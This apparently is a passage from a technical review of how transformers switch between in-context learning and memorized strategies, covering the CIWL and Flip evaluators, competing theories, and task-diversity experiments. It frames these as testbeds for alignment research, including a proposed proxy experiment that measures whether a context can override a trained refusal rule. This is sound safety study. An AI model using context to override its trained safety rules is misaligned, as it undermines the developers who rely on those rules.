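The CIWL evaluator puts the correct label in the context but leaves out the matching character. If X's label is 23, for example, the context might pair character P with 23 and character Q with 62. A network that relies on matching X to an earlier X has no match to use, so it can only choose at random between 23 and 62. If the network has stored X's label in its weights, it picks 23, even though the context pairs 23 with P.

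The Flip evaluator is the earlier test with swapped labels. When the context pairs X with 24 and Y with 23 and the query is X, copying from the context gives 24, and recalling the label from training gives 23. The evaluator reports the share of sequences in which the network follows the context, so 1 means the network always copies from the context and 0 means it always recalls the memorized label. Both evaluators compare only the network's scores for the two labels in the context.

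Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, the network could use either strategy. Its Flip score peaked early in this period, then fell past 0.5 to 0. The starting weights affected the exact timing, but the curves had the same shape across seeds.

### A hybrid of memory and context

Singh and colleagues originally described in-context learning as giving way to in-weights learning, but in the two-layer network, the strategy that replaced it still depended on the context. By the end of training, the network scored 98.7% on the CIWL evaluator. When neither X nor its label was in the context, it gave the right answer only 0.08% of the time, even in a run 16 times as long. Chance was 0.008%.

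The researchers call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network chooses the label in its context that it has learned to associate with the query. It also relies slightly on memory alone. With all attention heads removed, it still ranked the right label above the wrong one in 62% of cases. But cutting only the direct path responsible for this lowered the full network's performance by just two percentage points.

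The second-layer heads contribute most to the answer. Each attends from the query to the label that the character had in training, wherever that label appears in the context, and copies it to the output. To test the copying step, the researchers forced each head to divide its attention between the two labels in chosen proportions. The head's contribution to the answer followed those proportions almost perfectly.

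Eight small heads have to store 12,800 associations, and they seem to do so jointly. On average, they put only about 80% of their attention on the right label. Sharpening one head's attention improved that head on its own but often made the whole network worse. An experimenter trying to remove the memorized associations therefore cannot expect to find them in a single head.

### The same second layer, a different first layer

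The first layer contributes almost nothing to the output directly. Cutting its direct connection lowered accuracy on the CIWL evaluator from 98.7% to 98.5%. Its effect on the second layer is much larger. The researchers withheld the first layer's output in turn from the second layer's queries, its keys and its values, which are what a head reads from the positions it attends to:

| Second-layer input computed without the first layer | Accuracy on the CIWL evaluator |
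|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Queries | 95.4% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |

Without the first layer's contribution to keys or values, the two-layer network's accuracy with CIWL falls to roughly the 50% expected from guessing. This is surprising because a one-layer network trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well, so the two-layer network relies on a step that the strategy doesn't need.

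In-context learning fades because CIWL reuses the second half of the induction circuit. In the Flip example, the context reads X, 24, Y, 23, and the query is X. While in-context learning dominates, the first-layer heads act as previous-token heads, and a second-layer head matches the query X to the context and copies 24. Later, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself. The researchers believe that these heads turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, so that 23 resembles X even though it follows Y. The same second-layer head would then attend to 23 and copy it. They could not confirm this conversion directly, but they could test which layer was responsible for the switch.

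They did so by combining layers from different checkpoints of the same run. First they gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of training. After the initial plateau, these mixed networks behaved almost exactly like the original checkpoints, so the second layer from the end of training still supported in-context learning when paired with a first layer from earlier in training. Then they fixed the input weights and first layer at a chosen checkpoint and took the remaining weights from later checkpoints. The mixed networks still behaved like the chosen checkpoint. The shift from in-context learning to CIWL therefore happens in the first half of the network.

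The second-layer heads survive, but the pattern they match now comes from memory. An experimenter who tracked only these heads might wrongly conclude that the induction circuit had survived.

### Why in-context learning appears at all

Since CIWL eventually replaces in-context learning, the network might be expected to learn CIWL directly. The researchers first tested whether in-context learning is a necessary step toward CIWL. They prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. In-context learning never formed, but CIWL emerged on nearly the same schedule. This run is a ready-made control for an alignment experiment because it removes the transition to in-context learning and leaves most of the other learning in place.

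The researchers also considered whether the starting weights happened to contain most of an induction circuit. In the main run, three first-layer heads performed the previous-token step, and removing them when in-context learning was at its peak eliminated it. When the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off, other heads performed the step instead, and in-context learning appeared only slightly later.

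The better explanation is that CIWL helps in-context learning form. A network trained on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only in-context learning works, remained on a long plateau. The earlier character task also required in-context learning but was much easier, with far fewer characters and drawings. A new network learned quickly when it was given the second layer and output weights from a network that had ended up with CIWL.

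Those supplied weights came from a run that had gone through in-context learning, so they might have retained something from that phase. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network only on sequences of the CIWL-evaluator type, which in-context learning cannot solve. Its second layer still enabled in-context learning in a new network, but only if they took it from a point between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training. Before that the layer had learned too little, and afterwards it had probably become too specialized.

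Timing also limits how much CIWL can help in-context learning. When the researchers switched early checkpoints of this CIWL-only network to ordinary training data, in-context learning emerged and faded as usual. At later checkpoints, CIWL had already formed and in-context learning never appeared. For in-context learning to emerge, therefore, it must help the network perform the training task, it must share components with CIWL, and CIWL must develop slowly enough to give it time to form. With 1,600 classes and five drawings each, in-context learning did not emerge, presumably because CIWL formed too fast.

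The "coopetition" in the paper's title refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition. It complicates before-and-after measurements, because a strategy that does not yet control the output can already influence the one that does.

### A model with four vectors

To show that sharing and competition are enough to produce the rise and fall, the researchers built a minimal mathematical model. It learns four vectors by gradient descent. The vectors *b* and *c* stand for the shared second-layer components, *a* for the part that only in-context learning uses, and *d* for the part that only CIWL uses. Capital letters are the values each vector should reach. The loss is

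*L* = (‖*A*⊗*B*⊗*C* − *a*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖² + μ) × ‖*D*⊗*B*⊗*C* − *d*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖² + α‖*a*⊗*d*‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of the results. Because the loss multiplies the errors of the two strategies, learning either strategy removes most of the loss. The constant μ leaves a small loss if only in-context learning succeeds, which gives CIWL the long-run advantage. The last term penalizes keeping both *a* and *d*.

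A version with single numbers shows the incentives. With every target equal to 1 and μ = α = 0.1, the loss becomes

*L* = ((1 − *abc*)² + 0.1)(1 − *dbc*)² + 0.1*a*²*d*²

The loss is 1.1 when all four numbers are 0. In-context learning alone (*a* = *b* = *c* = 1 and *d* = 0) lowers it to 0.1, and CIWL alone (*b* = *c* = *d* = 1 and *a* = 0) lowers it to 0. With both, the loss is 0.1 again because of the penalty. In-context learning alone therefore reduces the loss almost as much as CIWL alone.

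In the simulations, *a*, *b* and *c* had 20 entries each and *d* had 160, which made *d* slower to learn, so in-context learning formed first. Then *d* caught up with the help of *b* and *c*, after which the penalty pushed *a* back toward zero. The error of the CIWL part also rose briefly in the simulation, just as in-context learning was almost complete. The researchers had not looked for this effect, but they found a similar rise when they re-examined the real network.

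With μ = 0, in-context learning formed first and stayed. The researchers chose both μ and the slower *d*, so the model does not explain why CIWL has an advantage in the real network. It does suggest that making in-context learning, the faster strategy, as accurate as CIWL should allow it to persist.

### Making in-context learning persist

In ordinary sequences, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, while CIWL links the query to a label that never varies. The researchers removed this disadvantage by making the relevant drawing in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so memorizing was as hard as before. With this change, in-context learning persisted, and the Flip score approached 1.

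This also helps explain the earlier observation that in-context learning fades faster when each class has more drawings. The change worked in the 12-layer network too, where the score showed no sign of falling over about 400 million sequences. That evidence is weaker because in-context learning had not completely faded in the ordinary run of the same length either.

Matched drawings give experimenters a second kind of control run, in which the host transition happens but the later loss does not. They also make the task easier, because the network only has to find an exact copy. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) and other work discussed below concern data where such shortcuts matter less, but *Contrast Matters* (2026) addresses the problem directly. It varied how closely the context examples resembled the target during fine-tuning, and measured blind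 copying of context labels separately from in-context learning. Training only on similar examples taught the task less well than training on contexts the paper calls contrastive, which best preserved both in-context and in-weights learning without blind copying. In the matched experiment, the high Flip score rules out copying a label at random, but the network could still be using a rule that works only for identical drawings.

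### A race between separate circuits

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains the contest without shared components. The model has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. The training data contain *K* random items, each with one of two labels. Each input contains *N* = 100 labelled items, including a copy of the query.

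In a simplified version, the attention layer does all the in-context learning, the feed-forward network does all the memorizing, and the model adds up their scores. The strength with which attention singles out the matching item is β, and the weight of that item's label in the answer is *w*. Early in training they grow at the rates

d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)(*e*^β − *c*₂*w*)

d*β*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)*we*^β

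Here *c*₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward network assigns to the wrong label, and *c*₂ is another quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on memorization. As the feed-forward network memorizes, *c*₁ falls toward zero and in-context learning slows. If memorization finishes first, in-context learning never appears.

In-context learning takes time proportional to the context length *N*, while memorizing *K* items takes time that grows roughly as *K*^0.7. The number of items at which in-context learning becomes faster than memorization should therefore grow as *N*^(1/0.7) ≈ *N*^1.43, so doubling the context length should multiply this threshold by about 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full network. With 100 items in the context, the threshold was near 10,000 items.

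Learning time depends exponentially on the starting value of β. Close to the threshold, some of about 250 runs with different seeds learned from context fairly soon, and the rest never did. An experimenter should choose a *K* well above the threshold, or many runs will have no transition to study.

Muşat and colleagues derived a time proportional to *N*² for the induction circuit to form, but their task differs from Nguyen and Reddy's. Nguyen and Reddy put each item and its label in the same token, so their network needs no previous-token head. It therefore has no first-layer step that could switch roles, as that step does in the two-layer character network.

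In their account, in-context learning fades because regularization removes whatever memorization has made unnecessary. Once attention finds the matching item reliably, the loss is approximately

*c*₃*e*^(−*w*) + λ*w*²/2

where λ is the strength of the penalty on *w*, and *c*₃ falls from about 1 toward 0 as the feed-forward network memorizes. Setting the derivative to zero gives *we*^*w* = *c*₃/λ. With λ = 0.001, *w* is about 5.25 before memorization and 0.57 once *c*₃ has fallen to 0.001. For a new item, where memory is no help, the probability of the right label drops from 99.5% to 64%.

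Without a penalty on *w*, the theory predicts no fading. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, in-context learning faded only when the attention layer was regularized more strongly than the feed-forward network. This conflicts with the 12-layer experiments, where in-context learning faded without any regularization and an overall penalty slowed the decline. Nguyen and Reddy reply that in larger models, the effects of one penalty on many interacting parts are hard to separate.

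They attribute the outcome in their own network to speed, since it had enough capacity to memorize every item, but they allow that capacity may matter elsewhere. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* later distinguished two thresholds in the diversity of the training data. The lower one reflects speed, because memorization slows as diversity grows, while the general circuit forms at about the same time regardless of diversity. The two thresholds explain why the outcome seems to depend on speed in some settings and on capacity in others.

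### Forgetting on purpose

Anand and colleagues focused more on how to control the balance than on why it shifts. They reset the word vectors throughout training, a method they call active forgetting. This preserved the ability to handle unseen words, but the vectors could no longer store anything useful.

Their remedy, temporary forgetting, resets the vectors only during the first part of training and then lets them develop normally. They tested it on an artificial language of 10,000 words, in which the network had to tell whether a word was a noun or an adjective. A few words were very common and most were rare. After temporary forgetting, the network used memory for common words and context for rare and unseen ones. A longer period of resets made the network rely more on context, while a very short one only sometimes preserved its ability to use context.

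To see which strategy the model was using, they again swapped nouns and adjectives, a test much like the Flip evaluator, and ran it separately for common and rare words. Their task favored the in-context strategy. One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective, so memory alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while context could reach 100%. Without these ambiguous words, no in-context solution emerged.

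They also adapted the method to GPT-2 large, which was already trained. For 2,000 further steps, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random vectors and restored the original word vectors after every update. The model became much better at completing simple logical arguments containing an unknown term, while ordinary further training left it poor at them. This is a proof of concept on one task, but it suggests that an experimenter could restore the ability late in training as well as preserve it.

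### Where the accounts agree and conflict

| | Where the memory is | Why in-context learning fades | What keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategy Coopetition* | Attention layers | CIWL is slightly better and takes over shared parts | Identical drawings in context and query |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Feed-forward network | Regularization shrinks attention once memory suffices | No stronger penalty on attention than on memory |
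| Anand and colleagues | Word vectors | Word vectors fill with information | Resetting the word vectors |

In all three accounts, memory develops more slowly than in-context learning and displaces it once memory is good enough. The accounts also fit the finding that more classes favour in-context learning, because more classes take longer to memorize.

The main disagreement is over how memorization affects in-context learning before replacing it. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, memorization can only slow in-context learning down, whereas in the two-layer character network the developing memory strategy speeds it up. The clamping experiments are strong evidence for this speed-up in that network, but they do not refute the theory of separate circuits for networks with a feed-forward part that can memorize by itself.

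The accounts also differ on whether the final strategy is pure memory. Nguyen and Reddy's task could hardly have revealed a hybrid strategy, in which the network uses memory but must also see the right label in the context before choosing it. With two possible labels and 100 labelled items, both labels are practically always in the context, so a hybrid network would behave just like one that used memory alone.

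Which kind of learning fades can depend on the task. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), in-context learning gave way to in-weights learning on Omniglot, but the reverse happened on a task of predicting points on sine curves. The two-layer result also depends on architecture. In-context learning emerged only when the network learned its own vectors for token positions, not with two common fixed schemes. With feed-forward layers and five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and then returned.

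### Which strategy is in control

The Flip evaluator measures which of two things a network does when it can do both, whereas most tests measure only whether it can do something. While the Flip score fell from its peak, the network could still copy new labels from the context and recall old ones, so separate tests of each ability would have missed much of the change. Similarly, a system may understand what people value without acting on it, a distinction over which Soares and Millidge disagree.

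An alignment proxy can use the same design. Suppose a marker character always has a refusal label in training. The test context pairs the marker with the label 24 and another character with the refusal label, then presents the marker again. If the network answers 24, the context has overridden the trained rule. At the same checkpoint, the experimenter should test whether the network can copy labels for unfamiliar characters, and whether it still gives the marker the refusal label when the context doesn't contradict that rule. If both abilities are intact and the Flip score moves, control has shifted between the context and the trained rule. If either has failed, the score may only reflect a lost ability.

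The refusal label has to appear somewhere in these contexts. Otherwise, a network that relies on CIWL may fail to refuse only because the label is missing, and the experimenter would mistake this for a failure of the proxy.

A score of 0.5 could mean that the network is guessing, that the two strategies are evenly matched on every input, or that the network follows memory for half the characters and context for the rest. Results for individual characters and the size of the gap between the two label scores would separate these cases. Comparing only two labels also hides any third answer the network would have given.

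A score of 0 doesn't show that in-context learning has gone, since a weaker strategy can lose every conflict and still work when nothing opposes it. The training data contain no flipped sequences, so the network has never received feedback on how to resolve such a conflict. That makes the test relevant to alignment, where developers also worry about choices that training left open. "Control" here means only which circuit has more influence on the output. Neither answer is inherently the aligned one. Following the context could represent obeying a legitimate instruction or abandoning a safety rule, and the experimenter has to decide which before training starts.

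## Switching between memorized tasks and a general rule

Researchers had to build special test sequences to find out which strategy a network used on labelled characters. Some simpler tasks allow a more direct test, because researchers can calculate exactly what a network would answer if it had memorized its training tasks and what it would answer if it had learned the general rule. They can then compare the network's real answers with both at every checkpoint.

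### Two predictors for linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to do linear regression in context. Each sequence has a hidden vector **w** of eight numbers. The input is up to 16 pairs, each with a random vector **x** and a number *y* equal to **w**·**x** plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer has to predict each *y* from the pairs before it.

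The researchers drew a fixed set of *M* hidden vectors before training, and every training sequence used one of them. Each hidden vector is a task, and *M* is the task diversity. The inputs and the noise were new in every sequence, so the network could memorize tasks but not sequences.

If **w** always comes from the training set, the best possible estimate is an average of the training vectors, weighted by how well each one fits the pairs so far:

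**ŵ** = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ**w**ᵢ, with *p*ᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(*y*ⱼ − **w**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

If **w** can be any vector drawn from a normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that is pulled slightly toward zero:

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**

Here X contains the earlier inputs as rows, **y** contains the earlier outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

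A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, and the first pair is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. The slope −1 misses by 2, so its weight relative to the slope 1 is *e*⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates a slope of 0.999, while ridge regression estimates 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Now suppose the true slope is 2 and the pair is *x* = 1, *y* = 2. Ridge regression estimates 1.6, and 1.95 after ten such pairs. The memorizing predictor stays at 1 however many pairs it receives, because it can only mix the two training slopes.

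### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer closely matched the memorizing predictor, doing almost as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to outperform that predictor on new tasks, and with about 32,000 it came close to ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training data while keeping the same tasks to locate the change more precisely. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data moved the transformer toward the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, more data moved it toward ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. A four-layer model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change this threshold.

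To test whether a transformer above the threshold was just remembering its many tasks imprecisely, the researchers blurred the memorizing predictor, replacing each training vector with a small cloud of possible vectors. Even with the best amount of blur, this predictor did worse on new tasks than the transformer.

The threshold depends on more than the data. It roughly doubled each time the length of the hidden vector doubled. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

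The threshold separates fully trained models that had different training data, but a before-and-after measurement requires a change within a single training run. Such changes happen below the threshold, where a network can approach the general solution and later move away from it.

### Approaching ridge regression and leaving it

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained 24 two-layer transformers from the same starting weights. The runs differed only in task diversity, and each larger set of tasks contained all the smaller ones.

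With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. With 362 or more, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed there. Networks with 182 or 256 tasks ended up in between. The error on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 training tasks and at step 14,700 with 128, so the general solution appeared within the first tenth of the 150,000-step run.

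The threshold in Carroll and colleagues' model is dozens of times lower than in the eight-layer model of Raventós and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues used a shallower but wider network and half the noise variance. Experimenters will have to find the threshold for their own set-up.

To explain the reversal, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from Bayesian statistics. After *n* training samples, the preference for the general solution over the memorizing one is approximately

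*c* ln *n* − *gn*

where *c* is the extra complexity of the memorizing solution and *g* is the extra loss of the general one. The first term is larger for moderate *n*, but the second grows faster. For instance, if *c* = 50 and *g* = 0.01, the preference switches to memorization at about 54,500 samples. Adding tasks brings the two predictors closer together, which reduces *g*. With *g* = 0.005, the switch comes at about 116,700 samples.

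The measurements partly support this account. The researchers estimated complexity from how quickly the loss rose when they perturbed the trained weights. The complexity of the memorizing networks grew with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the general solution first became transient. Unexpectedly, it stopped growing above 32 tasks.

A larger problem is that the formula predicts every network will eventually leave ridge regression, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have had too little capacity or training to memorize so many tasks, or may have become less able to change, though they reach no firm conclusion. They also ran the main experiment with only one set of starting weights.

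One of their methods could be useful for other host transitions. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and calculated the main directions in which these predictions varied. The second most important direction separated memorization from ridge regression, although the calculation used neither solution's formula. An experimenter could therefore look for a change of strategy without knowing the competing solutions beforehand.

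### Four algorithms for Markov chains

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, by Core Francisco Park, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and others, uses sequences from Markov chains with ten states. Edelman and colleagues drew a new chain for every sequence, but here each sequence comes from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains. A two-layer transformer can therefore either memorize the chains or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. It can also use the frequencies of single states or of pairs, which gives four algorithms:

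| | Uses single states | Uses pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (relies on memorized chains) | Favours chains whose usual state frequencies match the sequence | Favours chains whose transition probabilities match the sequence |
| Inference (relies on the sequence alone) | Predicts each state as often as it has occurred | Predicts from what has followed the current state |

Inference from pairs makes the same estimate as the statistical induction heads of Edelman and colleagues. If state 7 has followed four of the eight earlier occurrences of state 3, the estimated probability that 7 comes next is 5/18, or about 0.28. If one memorized chain fits the whole sequence far better than the others, retrieval uses that chain's probability for the same transition, which might be 0.6. Retrieval is more accurate on familiar chains, but inference from pairs works best on new ones.

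With 128 training chains, inference from pairs emerged at about step 600 of 107,978, and the error dropped sharply on both familiar and new chains. The error on new chains then slowly rose again as the network returned to retrieval.

The researchers described the network at each checkpoint as a weighted mixture of the four algorithms. They fitted the weights using only familiar chains, but the mixture still predicted the rise and fall of the error on new chains. In one variant, the loss on familiar chains fell smoothly while the fitted weights showed one algorithm replacing another. Preliminary evidence also comes from the network's feed-forward neurons. The researchers could reconstruct the training chains from these neurons after the network had returned to retrieval, but not while it relied on inference from pairs.

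*Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a workshop abstract on the same kind of task, mentions a "window of generalization" in its subtitle. It concludes that in-context learning requires a certain diversity of data. With that diversity, a general solution is transient if gradient descent can reach another solution that fits the training distribution better.

Wider networks can make the general solution harder to obtain. When Park and colleagues made the vectors four times longer, inference from pairs appeared only with 1,024 or more chains, 16 times as many as before. They think a wider network memorizes the chains faster. In the 12-layer character experiments, by contrast, greater width raised in-context accuracy and slowed its decline, so a change in width may not have the same effect in both setups.

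### Predicting which solution wins

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and others, turns the trade-off between loss and complexity into numerical predictions. The researchers studied linear regression, a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, and a simpler task in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and general predictors. The weight of the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + *e*^(−η)), where

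η = γ*N*^(1−α)Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K*₁^β − *K*₂^β)

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the general predictor's. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the complexities of the memorizing and general predictors, estimated by how much standard software can compress each one's code and data. The constants α, β and γ describe how the network learns, and the researchers fitted them to a sample of checkpoints from 11 training runs.

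Early in training, the complexity term makes η negative and the general predictor dominates. As *N* grows, the loss term outweighs the complexity term. Using three fitted constants and none of the networks' weights, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression outputs. Average agreement on the labelling task was 92%. The predictions also held for combinations of task diversity and training time outside the fitting data.

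Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over:

*N** = [ln 2 × (*K*₁^β − *K*₂^β) / (γΔ*L*)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before the switch. More tasks also reduce Δ*L*, which delays the switch further. In the urn task, the researchers confirmed that this time grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observed switches came later than predicted.

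Raventós and colleagues measured an earlier moment, when their small model came closest to ridge regression, and found that the time to reach it grew only as about *M*^0.47. If both results hold in the same experimental task, adding tasks lengthens the interval between the closest approach and the switch. That would give an experimenter more time to take measurements while the model relies on the general solution.

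The two groups reported different results for networks trained on very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues reported that further training only brings such a network closer to the general predictor. In the urn task, networks with high task diversity still drifted slowly toward memorization. The urn and regression tasks differ, so the drift does not refute the regression result, but it does mean that a high-diversity run is a safe control only for training lengths that someone has tested.

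The formula applies only after the network has moved beyond simpler strategies, such as always predicting the average. Experimenters can therefore use it to work out when the network loses the general solution, but not when the solution first appears. To study sudden gains, they would have to find that point from the checkpoints.

### Many modular-arithmetic tasks

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) combines in-context learning with the modular arithmetic of the grokking experiments. Each task is a function *ax* + *by* modulo 29, and the 29 choices each for *a* and *b* give 841 tasks. The transformer sees up to 32 worked examples but is never given *a* or *b*. For example, if the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 3 and 5, then *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, so (4, 5) gives 3 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 37, which is 8 modulo 29.

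He et al. held back some tasks and some input pairs from training. Depending on the amount of data, a six-layer transformer could succeed on only the examples it had seen, on new inputs for familiar tasks, on new tasks with familiar inputs, or on new tasks with new inputs. It needed at least 256 training tasks to solve new ones. As this ability appeared, its accuracy on the training tasks fell, which suggests that it no longer relied on a list of memorized tasks.

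With exactly 256 training tasks, the two-layer model failed on new tasks. The four-layer model learned to solve them and kept the ability, while the six-layer model learned to solve them but lost the ability with further training.

These networks gain a broader ability than a network that has grokked only addition. Subtraction, for example, is the task with *a* = 1 and *b* = 28. If it were held out, a network with the general solution could still perform it from examples. The ability is still narrow, because every task has the same form.

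Training is also sensitive to how the tasks are chosen and batched. He and colleagues chose the training tasks in structured groups of four and included each task equally often in every batch. With randomly sampled batches, the model learned none of the tasks. Adding examples of an alignment proxy could upset this balance.

### Measuring the switch and controlling it

Knowing both solutions lets an experimenter date a transition from the network's outputs alone. Wurgaft and colleagues reduce the comparison to one number,

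½ + (*d*_G − *d*_M) / 2*d*_GM

where *d*_G and *d*_M are the network's distances from the general and memorizing predictors, and *d*_GM is the distance between the two predictors. The result is 0 for a network that matches the general predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. An untrained network that is equally far from both scores 0.5, like one halfway between them, so the experimenter should record the separate distances too.

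Varying the number of training tasks provides a control run. In the set-up of Carroll and colleagues, a network trained on 64 tasks approaches the behavior of ridge regression and then moves away from it, while one trained on 512 tasks stays close to it. Both networks can have the same architecture, starting weights and number of training sequences, and the second network's tasks include all of the first's. New tasks are also a natural way to test whether the proxy extends beyond familiar situations.

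The proxy has to suit a network that handles only numbers or states. In the Markov-chain task, it could be a rule that one particular state must always follow an added eleventh state. This rule changes the best possible predictions, so the experimenter should either include it in both predictors or measure the distances on sequences without the eleventh state.

The general solution appears so early in that task that the network may not have learned the proxy yet. Park and colleagues found that replacing their fixed scheme for token positions with learned vectors considerably delayed inference from pairs. In a run with 128 chains, the network relied on single-state retrieval for a long time before it began inferring from pairs. Using learned vectors would therefore leave more time to measure the network before the general solution appears.

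The four regression, Markov-chain and arithmetic set-ups need moderate amounts of computation:

| | Transformer | Training | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | 8 layers, vectors of length 128 | 500,000 steps of 256 sequences | About 4 TPU hours |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2 layers, 2.65 million parameters | 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences | 3–4 TPU hours |
| Park and colleagues | 2 layers, vectors of length 64 | 107,978 steps of 128 sequences | 3.5 hours, with five runs sharing a GPU |
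| He and colleagues | 2 to 6 layers, vectors of length 512 | 200,000 steps of 1,024 sequences | Roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations for 6 layers |

Sixty full runs of the Markov-chain experiment would take about 42 hours on one GPU. An experimenter interested only in the sudden gain could stop each run after 2,000 steps and finish all sixty in under an hour.

Like language models, the regression and Markov-chain networks make predictions throughout each sequence and almost never see the same sequence twice. But their data contain no words, facts or instructions, and each network learns only one family of problems. Some changes are also gradual. At a fixed amount of training, the regression networks shift smoothly from one predictor to the other as the number of tasks grows, and the return to memorization can take most of a run. The Markov-chain task has the clearest sudden gain of these experiments,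 while linear regression is better suited to studying how a network slowly shifts from a general rule back to memorization.

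## Sudden gains in language models themselves

Discussions of sudden gains often confuse three comparisons. The first is between checkpoints of a single training run, where the same network gains an ability as its weights change. The second is between models of different sizes, each trained from scratch. The third is between released products, such as a company's new model and the one it replaces.

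Only a jump within one training run can serve as a host transition, because the same network then learns an alignment proxy and later gains the ability. A large model inherits no trained behaviour from a smaller one. Successive products may share weights, but developers often change the data, the training methods and the surrounding software between releases, and may repeat the safety training. If good behaviour failed in the new product, any of these changes could be the cause.

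### Syntax in a masked language model

A language model's training loss usually falls smoothly, apart from a bump when induction heads form. BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, is a clear exception. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on Wikipedia and books with three random seeds, and each time the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

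The drop began as some attention heads started to attend to grammatically related words. To fill in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, for example, a model can use the verb "builds", which takes "nests" as its object, and the adjective "ugly", which describes it. For each such grammatical relation, the researchers picked the head that was best at finding the related word and counted how often its strongest attention fell on that word. Their score for this "syntactic attention structure" spiked early in the drop and then levelled off.

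Grammatical ability followed while the loss was still falling. The measure was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other contains an error, such as "himself" where "themselves" belongs. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Chen and colleagues date both changes with a formula that an experimenter could apply to any score *f*. The break is the step *t* with the largest value of

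[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. If four successive checkpoints score 10, 12, 40 and 42, the value is 28 − 2 = 26 at the second checkpoint and 2 − 28 = −26 at the third, so the break is at the second.

To test whether the attention pattern causes the grammatical ability, they added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows:

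| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, neither the attention score nor the grammar score had a clear break. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability, but the figures support a weaker claim. The suppressed model still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary model, and they accept that it learned other ways to handle some of the grammar. Looking only at finished models would have missed the connection, because syntactic attention did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models with different seeds.

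Suppressing syntactic attention provides a control run but is a poor way to postpone the transition. After about 6,000 steps without syntactic attention, the model began to learn a different strategy, which seems to rely on more distant context. When the researchers lifted the penalty well before that point, the attention spike came earlier and was larger than usual, but when they lifted it long afterwards, the spike never came. Similarly, an experimenter who suppresses copying so that induction heads form later, in a more capable model, risks preventing them from forming at all.

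The models that did worst on every measure were those whose penalty was lifted while the other strategy was emerging. Adding the proxy or changing the training settings midway through a transition could therefore harm a model in ways unrelated to the new ability.

BERT is a fairly realistic test bed because it is a full 12-layer transformer that learns from natural text under ordinary conditions, although it learns by filling in gaps, while current language models predict the next token. The mechanism is less clear than in the small artificial tasks. The intervention shows that syntactic attention matters, but nobody has worked out the whole computation the way Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

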